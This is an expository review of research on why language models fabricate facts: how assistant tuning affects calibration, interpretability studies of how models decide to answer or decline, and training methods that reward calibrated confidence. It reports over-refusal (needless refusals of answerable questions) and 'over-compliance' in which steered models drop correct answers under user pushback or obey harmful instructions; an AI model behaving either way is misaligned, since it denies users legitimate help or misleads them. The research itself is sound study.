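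### Greater confidence without better ranking

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests. The calibration of the answer probabilities got worse after tuning in all nine combinations of model and test. The models' stated confidence also rose in all nine, but its calibration improved in six.

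In five of those six, the base model's stated confidence was below its accuracy, and tuning narrowed the gap. In the three where calibration got worse, the base model was also underconfident, but tuning left it overconfident by more than it had been underconfident. Llama 3.1 8B shows both results. On grade-school science questions, the base and tuned versions were both right 82% of the time. Average confidence rose from 49% to 90% with tuning, so the calibration error fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 48% to 92% while accuracy rose only from 64% to 68%, and the error grew from 16.6 to 23.7 points. The tuned model's average confidence was about the same on both tests, so it was well calibrated only on the easier one.

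These results don't reproduce the advantage that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence. After tuning, stated confidence was less well calibrated than the answer probabilities in eight of the nine combinations and equally well calibrated in the other. Tian and colleagues tested much larger commercial models on different questions, so their finding may still hold for those models.

Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for each answer. In every combination, the explanations were more alike after tuning. The researchers repeated the comparison on one test, using only questions where the base and tuned versions chose the same answer and explanations of equal length, and the difference remained. A user who asks the same question several times therefore learns less from agreement between a tuned model's replies than from the same agreement between a base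 model's.

Computer code can be used to test whether such confidence matches correctness, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared base and tuned versions of two coding models on 378 short Python tasks. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in each program.

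Tuning raised confidence in failing programs in both models. In OpenCoder, it rose from 87% to 92%, and confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount. The AUROC, here the chance that a passing program has higher confidence than a failing one, therefore hardly changed, from 0.52 to 0.51. In DeepSeek-Coder, the AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. The base version tended to be more confident in failing programs than in passing ones. Tuning reversed this even as it raised confidence in the failures, though the new ranking was only slightly better than chance.

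### From multiple choice to open questions

When a model confidently picks an option on a multiple-choice test, it hasn't invented the answer, because the researchers wrote it. To study whether a model makes up birthdays, we need tests in which the model writes its own answer. In the largest such comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, mathematics and SimpleQA's difficult factual questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled responses.

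Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered directly, and small ones did as well as large ones. Many tuned models were overconfident. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer to a school maths problem was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of their samples than that accuracy would justify. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a calibrated model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed, which it can't do for a problem it hasn't yet worked through. Some of the miscalibration in today's reasoning models may therefore come from the reasoning itself and not from their training as assistants.

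A base model can be well calibrated in this sense and still make things up. If it is asked 50 times for an obscure scientist's birthday and its most common answer appears only twice, its confidence in that date is 4%. The model is perfectly calibrated if answers given with 4% confidence are right 4% of the time, but at least 48 of these 50 answers are wrong. The model makes these errors before any tuning. Tuning could then make it give the same date all 50 times, which would hide its uncertainty even from someone who asked repeatedly.

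In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for errors of that second kind. They asked base and tuned versions of five models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 of these errors, and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 10–26% in the tuned ones. This share is better evidence of worse calibration than the counts are, because the tuned models also gave more near-certain right answers.

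Most of these errors were stable. When the researchers drew ten more samples from the tuned models for each near-certain error, 68% produced the same false answer again. They also tested whether the spread of meanings among sampled answers could separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, so a check that works on a base model may be almost useless on the assistant made from it.

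This study's totals are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after tuning, whereas it rose on MMLU in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment. The base models saw sample questions and answers while the tuned models used their chat templates, which may have lowered the tuned models' scores. Second, the study measures confidence as the geometric mean of token probabilities, which favours long answers. If one token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 60% and the others have 100%, the mean is 95%. A tuned model that puts a name in a full sentence could therefore count as near-certain even if it gives the name no higher probability than the base model does.

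Huang and colleagues also removed the chat template from three of the tuned models and gave them the base models' prompt.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the near-certain errors, but their figures don't support this for every model. Removing the chat template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3. Without it, the tuned models still gave 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models, so the weights clearly matter, but the template seems to matter much more on open questions than it did on MMLU. Part of the template's effect may come from longer answers. Some counts also differ from those in the main comparison, where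 tuned Qwen3 8B gave 1,768 near-certain errors, compared with 924 here.

In a test on a smaller set of questions, a prompt that asked for uncertainty removed only 5.6% of the near-certain errors made by the tuned version of Llama 3, and the model kept only 65% of its right answers.

### Which part of the training

A tuned model from a large developer has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and often training that rewards correct answers, so comparing it with its base model measures only their combined effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three Mistral versions, and their results pointed to preference training as the stage that damaged calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* gives further evidence that the training method matters.

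*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on the same data, one by supervised fine-tuning, one by reinforcement learning and one by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The supervised copy was well calibrated, with an error of 3.4 points and an AUROC of 0.88. The reinforcement learning copy had an AUROC of 0.81, and the DPO copy behaved similarly. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised training seems able to restore calibration that an earlier stage has damaged. But the training data included practice in judging answers on the same seven tasks used for testing, and ordinary example conversations don't include such practice.

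Huang and colleagues isolated preference training by continuing to train an already tuned Mistral 7B with DPO. The model made 1,615 near-certain errors before this training, 1,630 after one pass through the data, and 2,409 after eight passes, when its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped how far training could separate the preferred response from the rejected one, the model made 1,559 near-certain errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. Prolonged preference training can thus produce near-certain errors by itself. But the first pass added only 15, so nearly all of the model's near-certain errors after one pass came from earlier training.

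Their comparison of successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that supervised fine-tuning also contributes, by narrowing the range of answers before preference training makes the most likely answer even more dominant. This seems to conflict with the good calibration of supervised models in the other two studies, but a narrower range doesn't harm calibration if accuracy rises to match.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) describes another controlled comparison, between a supervised and a reinforced version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mixture of maths problems. The supervised version was trained only on a stronger model's correct solutions. When asked to estimate a problem's difficulty before working on it, this version had an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Training on correct solutions evidently did little to help it predict which problems would be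 hard for it. However, both this experiment and the one with three copies of Qwen3 started from a model that was already an assistant, so neither can show what the first round of assistant training did.

Tuned models also give a narrower range of answers to requests that don't depend on knowledge. In their review of miscalibration, Hu and colleagues cite a test in which Llama-2-13B-chat, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, put more than 60% of its probability on 5. Copying a better-informed speaker can't explain this concentration, because no expert knows the right random number. A model could still pick up some bias by imitating people, who have favourite numbers too.

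## How the network chooses to answer or decline

A tuned model may give the same invented birthday fifty times in a row, so its answers alone reveal little about whether it has learned the real one. The computation behind an answer can reveal more. For each token it reads, a network computes a list of numbers called activations, and every layer adds its results to the list. The final list for the last token of the prompt determines the probabilities of the first token of the reply. That token may begin a date or an admission of ignorance, so the activations contain much of the decision before the model writes anything.

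Researchers look for this decision with probes, the simple classifiers described earlier. To test whether a pattern matters, they use steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and observing how the reply changes. To find patterns worth testing, they use sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector $x$ as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

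Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, $a_j(x)$ measures how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using many features at once, so nearly all the $a_j$ are zero for any one token. Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it, but these names are interpretations. A feature that reliably precedes a refusal may not cause it, so steering experiments are better evidence of what a feature does than its name is.

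### Names the model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then measured how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four subjects. One of these is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers.

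The autoencoders came from a public set trained on the base models with pretraining text, so these features exist before assistant training. They also control refusals in the chat version. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature raised its refusal rate to nearly 100%. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to describe.

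The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the activations, so adding them shows that the direction can produce refusals but not how much it contributes at its normal strength. Removing the direction gives better evidence that the model ordinarily uses it.

The unknown-name feature affects recall as well as refusal. In these models, certain attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the question, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too. If the feature activates by mistake, a model might therefore fail to retrieve a birthday it has stored.

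A model may register internally whether it knows a name and still misreport this when asked. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones and distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on passages about undisclosed matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The test covered only questions the model answered, so the model gave wrong answers even while a feature associated with missing information was active.

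### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced the decision to answer or decline in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how features activate or suppress one another and raise or lower the score of a particular next token. One name they tested was Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

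The graphs suggest that the chat version of the decision works as follows.

1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. At the same time, the word "sport" activates features that favour the name of a sport.
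4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model writes "Basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate them strongly enough, so the apology wins.

Steering experiments supported most of this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions worked only when they were very strong. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

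This mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model decline. Recognising Karpathy's name had been enough to trigger an answer without knowledge of what he wrote, and a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

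In Claude 3.5 Haiku, then, assistant training discourages guessing, and the false citation occurs when that restraint fails. The imitation hypothesis's first prediction was the opposite, that switching on the assistant role should increase fabrication. The same model made up an answer when completing a plain-text sentence about a person's sport, but declined to name a sport in the chat. This is a single example, and the two prompts differ in wording as well as format. The result also depends on Anthropic having trained the model to avoid such guesses when it speaks as the Assistant. With different training, the same chat markers could have encouraged an answer.

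Comparisons of base and chat models also suggest that assistant training adds parts of the mechanism for declining. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models, to find features specific to the chat model. These included features for refusals, false claims by the user, missing information in a request, and information the model can't access. The known-name and unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found were already in the base model. It is plausible that pretraining teaches the network to recognise names and assistant training teaches it to decline when it doesn't recognise one.

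Role prompts can also affect whether the model answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which a prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student, and a user asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the right answer, 3√3, with no role prompt or when told that it was a graduate student. The attribution graph showed that features for speaking as a child strengthened the "I don't know" response. A feature for difficult problems also contributed, and the model did answer under the preschool prompt when the number was 25.

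Here the role made the model decline a question it could answer. This shows one way a character can lead a model to abstain, much as persona vectors do. The experiment didn't test whether playing an expert can stop the model from saying "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

### A brake that comes late

Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) classifies each response as consistent with a reference description of the subject, hallucinated, or abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave consistent responses 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Other models declined much more often, including GPT-5-Mini at 50% and GPT-oss-20B at 56%. *KGHaluBench* warns that so many refusals limit a model's usefulness.

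Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the balance between answering and declining in ten tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the score $z$ of the most likely token that begins an admission of ignorance, $a^*$, and subtracted it from the score of the most likely other token, $c^*$:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

A positive margin favours answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

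Each layer adds its results to the activations, so the margin is approximately the sum of the contributions from every attention head and feed-forward layer. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the running total through the network. It rose towards answering over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. It then fell sharply on the questions the models declined. On the unanswerable questions they answered, it kept rising for a while and fell too late. The researchers conclude that components favouring abstention act late and are often too weak to overcome the accumulated push towards an answer.

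They also sorted the important components into those that promote answering and those that promote declining, but this division is less convincing. When they removed the components labelled as promoting answers, the models answered more often: they switched from declining to answering on 31.7% of questions and the other way on only 3.4%. The labels depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering or declining overall. The components labelled as promoting answers seem to be where the models best distinguish the two kinds of question, so removing them takes away much of what leads the models to decline.

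Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless refusals from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. A small classifier that used the individual contributions chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margin, and cut needless refusals to 13%. The networks therefore contain information about whether a question is answerable that they don't fully use.

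All this concerns questions that nobody could answer or that a supplied passage doesn't answer. The question of Kalai's birthday is different because it looks like thousands of answerable questions, and the only reason for this model to decline it is that the model doesn't know the date.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Cheng Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of false answers in single neurons, the smallest units of the feed-forward layers. They asked six models TriviaQA questions, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without ever declining. For each neuron, they measured the share it contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these shares, with a penalty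 that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero.

The selection kept fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that was about 35 of 348,160. The table compares the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, with that of classifiers built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last two columns cover questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist.

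| Model | TriviaQA, random neurons | TriviaQA, selected neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

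The selected neurons did better than random ones in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, where they did worse. Gao and colleagues describe the neurons as robust across all these settings, but the exception matters because a confident answer about something that doesn't exist is the clearest case of fabrication in the study.

The researchers next multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The trend wasn't always smooth. Gemma 3 4B, for example, abandoned correct answers more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of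 truth or safety, and that inventing an answer is one form of it.

How the neurons were selected doesn't by itself support that interpretation. The classifier compared wrong answers with right ones, and the model had complied with the request in both cases. The two groups differ in whether the model retrieved the fact, so the neurons may mainly register failed or uncertain recall. The evidence for compliance comes from the amplification experiments. But a model whose recall becomes less certain might also give in more easily to a user's false claim. That would explain three of the four effects, though it would hardly explain the greater obedience to harmful instructions.

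### A test of the neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The selected neurons again predicted false answers. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions taken from web searches.

Steering had much smaller effects. Silencing the neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and silencing those in MedGemma lowered its accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points. Silencing random neurons from the same layers in Gemma lowered its accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one of the 2.4 points may be specific to the selected neurons. The drop is also surprising, since silencing neurons that cause false answers shouldn't make a model less accurate. This may be because the scoring counted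 refusals as incorrect, so a model that declined more often would have scored lower.

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether these neurons carry a signal that others lack. If many neurons carry nearly the same signal, a method that keeps only a few will choose among them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different lists, and no neuron appeared in the lists for all three question sets. Yet a classifier trained on one set still worked on the others, so the signal is real. It seems to be spread over large groups of similar neurons, and a short list of "hallucination neurons" is a sample from them. Both models are small members of one family, so the result may not hold for others.

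### Models that answer by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer in a very different way from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study asked the model 784 questions about well-known and obscure facts from before its knowledge cutoff and about events after it. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147, all of which were about events after the cutoff.

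The model got 102 of the 153 obscure older questions wrong without declining any of them. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger. Nearly every question about later events mentioned a year, and the refusals almost always began with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. Recent dates therefore seem to trigger the refusals, rather than a general lack of knowledge. A question about Kalai's birthday contains no recent date, so a model that declines on this basis would probably make up a birthday.

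Among questions that the model refused or got wrong, a probe could still tell the two apart 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier that saw only features of the question. Kazei then steered the model by shifting its activations along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt. On 30 questions that the model had answered incorrectly, a shift nearly as large as the activations made 97% of the replies open with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and went on to give an answer.

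Forcing the reply to begin with such words, without changing the activations, produced the same result, with about a third of replies ending as refusals. The direction seems to control how the reply opens, and ordinary text prediction determines what follows. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction left at least 93% of correct answers correct but turned most refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing the refusals didn't uncover hidden knowledge.

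Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for any that marked invented answers and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing. Several other features accompanied refusals, including one whose direction could produce a refusal's opening words. The search used a single dictionary at one layer, which captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so a feature marking invented answers might exist elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that the model attempts every question in the same way and produces an invented answer when the fact is missing.

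Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless recognition suppresses that response, whereas Qwen3-1.7B answers by default unless a cue interrupts it. Llama 3.2 3B, with about the same overall accuracy as Qwen, declined 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it couldn't answer, compared with 147 of 393 for Qwen. Kazei suggests that assistant training sets the default, and notes that Llama 3's developers trained it specifically to decline questions it gets wrong. The study also places Gemma 2 with Claude among the models that decline by default, but this is harder to accept because Gemma-2-9B rarely declined in *KGHaluBench*.

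The mechanism that keeps a model from guessing may also overlap with the one that makes it refuse harmful requests. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. They used the average difference in activations to compute separate directions for missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-4B along any of these directions also changed how often it declined the other kinds of question, mostly when steered in the middle layers, while random vectors had no effect. If the overlap is large, training a model to stop refusing harmless requests might also make it more likely to guess, but the experiment steered a finished model and didn't test such training.

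### What base models already contain

Gao and colleagues argue that their hallucination neurons come from pretraining. They applied the classifiers from the six tuned models to each model's base version. The classifiers still separated wrong answers from right ones well above chance in all six, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. They also compared the neurons' weights before and after assistant training. These neurons had changed far less than most others in Mistral Small, and somewhat less than average in the Gemma and Llama models. Gao and colleagues infer that the circuits behind hallucination, including the tendency to comply, exist before assistant training.

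The evidence shows that a base model contains signals that predict error, but not that it already has a habit of complying. Retrieving Einstein's birthday and assembling a date for Kalai are different computations, and a classifier can detect the difference even if the network has no tendency to satisfy requests. Neither of the two analyses includes the experiment needed to show the habit, which would have to amplify the neurons in a base model and find that the model accepts more false premises, or gives dates where it would otherwise have written that the date is unknown.

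A neuron's effect can change even if its weights stay stable, because the effect also depends on the input it gets from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output. Assistant training can change both. For example, Gemma's unknown-name feature exists in the base model, but it controls refusals of a kind that Google trained the chat version to give. Neurons that only correlate with failed recall in a base model could come to influence compliance in the same way.

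A base model may invent facts even without a habit of complying with requests. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned model, received the sentence about Michael Batkin without the chat format, it named a sport although nobody had asked a question. Sentences like that usually continue with a sport in the training text, so a base model would be likely to name one too. Pretraining would then supply both the guess and the signal that the name is unfamiliar, and assistant training would determine whether the signal stops the guess. Scoring that gives "I don't know" no credit could weaken the signal's effect without adding a new mechanism for inventing answers, which would fit how refusals nearly disappeared in Shi and colleagues' models. Researchers could check this by comparing a model before and after such training. The unknown-name features should still activate on unfamiliar names afterwards but no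 longer lead the model to decline.

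## Teaching a model to stop where its knowledge ends

A model's activations may show that a name is unfamiliar even when the model invents a birthday for that person. Developers have tried to train models to act on such signals, and the results also test the explanations of hallucination. If models guess because their training answers contain facts they don't know, matching those answers to what they know should reduce the guessing. Changing the scoring should reduce it if models guess because guesses score well, even if the example answers stay the same.

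### Finding out what a model knows

Developers have to test what a model knows before they can match training answers to its knowledge. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model each question in a training set and compared its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tuned the model on the same questions, each followed by the correct answer and a prompt asking whether the model was sure it had answered from its own knowledge. Each example ended with "I am sure" if the base model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

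This format still trains the model to write answers it doesn't know. If asked for Kalai's birthday, a model trained this way would give a date and then add that it was unsure. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that replaces the unknown answer with an expression of uncertainty.

Meta used a similar procedure for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the aim as training the model to "know what it knows" rather than adding knowledge. The steps below illustrate the procedure with an imaginary chemist.

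1. The developers take a passage from the pretraining text, such as an obituary that gives the chemist's birthday as 14 March.
2. Llama 3 reads the passage and writes a question about it, such as when the chemist was born.
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times.
4. Acting as a judge, Llama 3 compares each answer with the passage.
5. It also judges whether each answer is informative. A specific date is, while a vague reply isn't.
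6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training answer.

Suppose Llama 3 answers the same question about a date ten times. If seven answers give the correct date, 14 March, the model has retained the fact and should keep answering. If it gives ten different wrong dates, the training answer becomes a refusal. These questions all come from text the model was trained on, so the procedure finds facts that it failed to retain. Kalai's birthday may never have been in that text, and to decline that question the model would have to generalize from facts it failed to retain to facts it was never trained on.

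A variant of R-Tuning sorts questions without using the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question $q$ and computes their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

where $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a_j$. Seven answers of 14 March and three other dates give an entropy of 0.94, while ten different dates give 2.30. The half of the training questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" label. But if the model said 4 March all ten times, the entropy would be zero, and the method would treat a stable error as knowledge.

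Checking samples against the correct answer avoids that mistake but allows lucky guesses. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as unknown only if none of 256 sampled answers is right. If a model asked for people's birthdays guessed a random date each time, about half of the birthdays would count as known, since the chance of at least one correct guess is $1-(364/365)^{256} \approx 0.505$.

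After R-Tuning, three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters declined to answer 87% to 99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined 1% to 35% of them, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. These figures don't show how often the models refused questions they could answer.

### Learning from more accurate answers

If the mismatch explanation is right, training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues tested this in *FLAME* (2024) with Llama 2 7B. They had the base model write biographies of 500 people twice, once from memory and once with documents from a search system. They trained separate copies of the model on each set, then had them write biographies of 183 people from memory. An automatic checker split each biography into single claims and judged whether each was accurate.

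| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Untuned, with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on retrieved biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| Trained to prefer its own more accurate biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
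| Trained to prefer retrieved biographies to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The biographies written with retrieved documents were much more accurate, yet the model trained on them did worse than the one trained on its own biographies. Mistakes in the training answers can't explain this result, and a difference in ability between teacher and student can't either, because the same network wrote both sets. The network had documents when it wrote the more accurate set, but the trained model had none. This is the situation in Leo Gao's argument about copying a better-informed speaker.

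The gap was only 2.2 points with fine-tuning alone, but 18 points with preference training. Each preference pair rewarded whatever distinguished a biography written with retrieved documents from one written from memory. A model without the documents can imitate the extra detail but has to make up the content, and nearly all the additional claims were false.

Removing the mismatch seems to have prevented damage without making the model more truthful. Fine-tuning the model on biographies it had written left it slightly below its untuned score. The improvement to 41.6% came from training on pairs in which the checker had picked out the more accurate biography, which rewarded truth directly.

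Lin and colleagues then turned Llama 2 70B into a general assistant by fine-tuning it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The base model, given five sample biographies in its prompt, wrote biographies in which 53.1% of the claims were true. Fine-tuning lowered this to 44.7%. When the researchers instead used the base model's own answers for the factual instructions and kept the human ones for the rest, 49.5% of the claims were true, and the assistant followed instructions about as well as the one trained only on human answers.

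Matching therefore recovered more than half of the loss on biographies. Some of the remaining loss may come from length. The assistants made 39 to 48 claims per biography, compared with 29 for the base model, and a longer biography has to include more obscure facts. On a mixed set of 141 knowledge questions, the share of true claims was nearly the same with either kind of training answer.

Preference training for helpfulness raised the assistant's false claims from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography, because the reward favoured long, detailed responses. Adding preference pairs for accuracy, and starting from the assistant with matched answers, brought false claims down to 28.5 without reducing the number of true ones. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a rarely mentioned name, the standard assistant wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the new one wrote a short one. Like the cautious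 models that Kang and colleagues trained, the new assistant learned to say less about unfamiliar people.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can also give its best guess and state how likely it is to be right. To train this, developers can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted such a score from the usual one point for a correct answer:

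$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under one-point scoring, all three would average 0.3. With the new reward, an honest model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right averages $p^2$, so it also gains by choosing its most likely answer. It gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules can favor such an answer. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, and the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

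Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with paragraphs of evidence. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table shows calibration error in percentage points and AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. "Other tests" are six sets of questions on different subjects.

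| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| One-point reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one point and made the model's stated confidence more useful for finding errors. The model trained on one-point rewards improved only slightly when asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, with its calibration error falling from 37 to 34 points. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the calibration reward.

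This training doesn't teach a model to abstain. Guessing a birthday with a stated confidence near zero gets a reward slightly above zero on average, so the model should still name a date. The user sees an accurate confidence figure beside the answer, or a program can hide answers below a set confidence level.

### Learning when to decline

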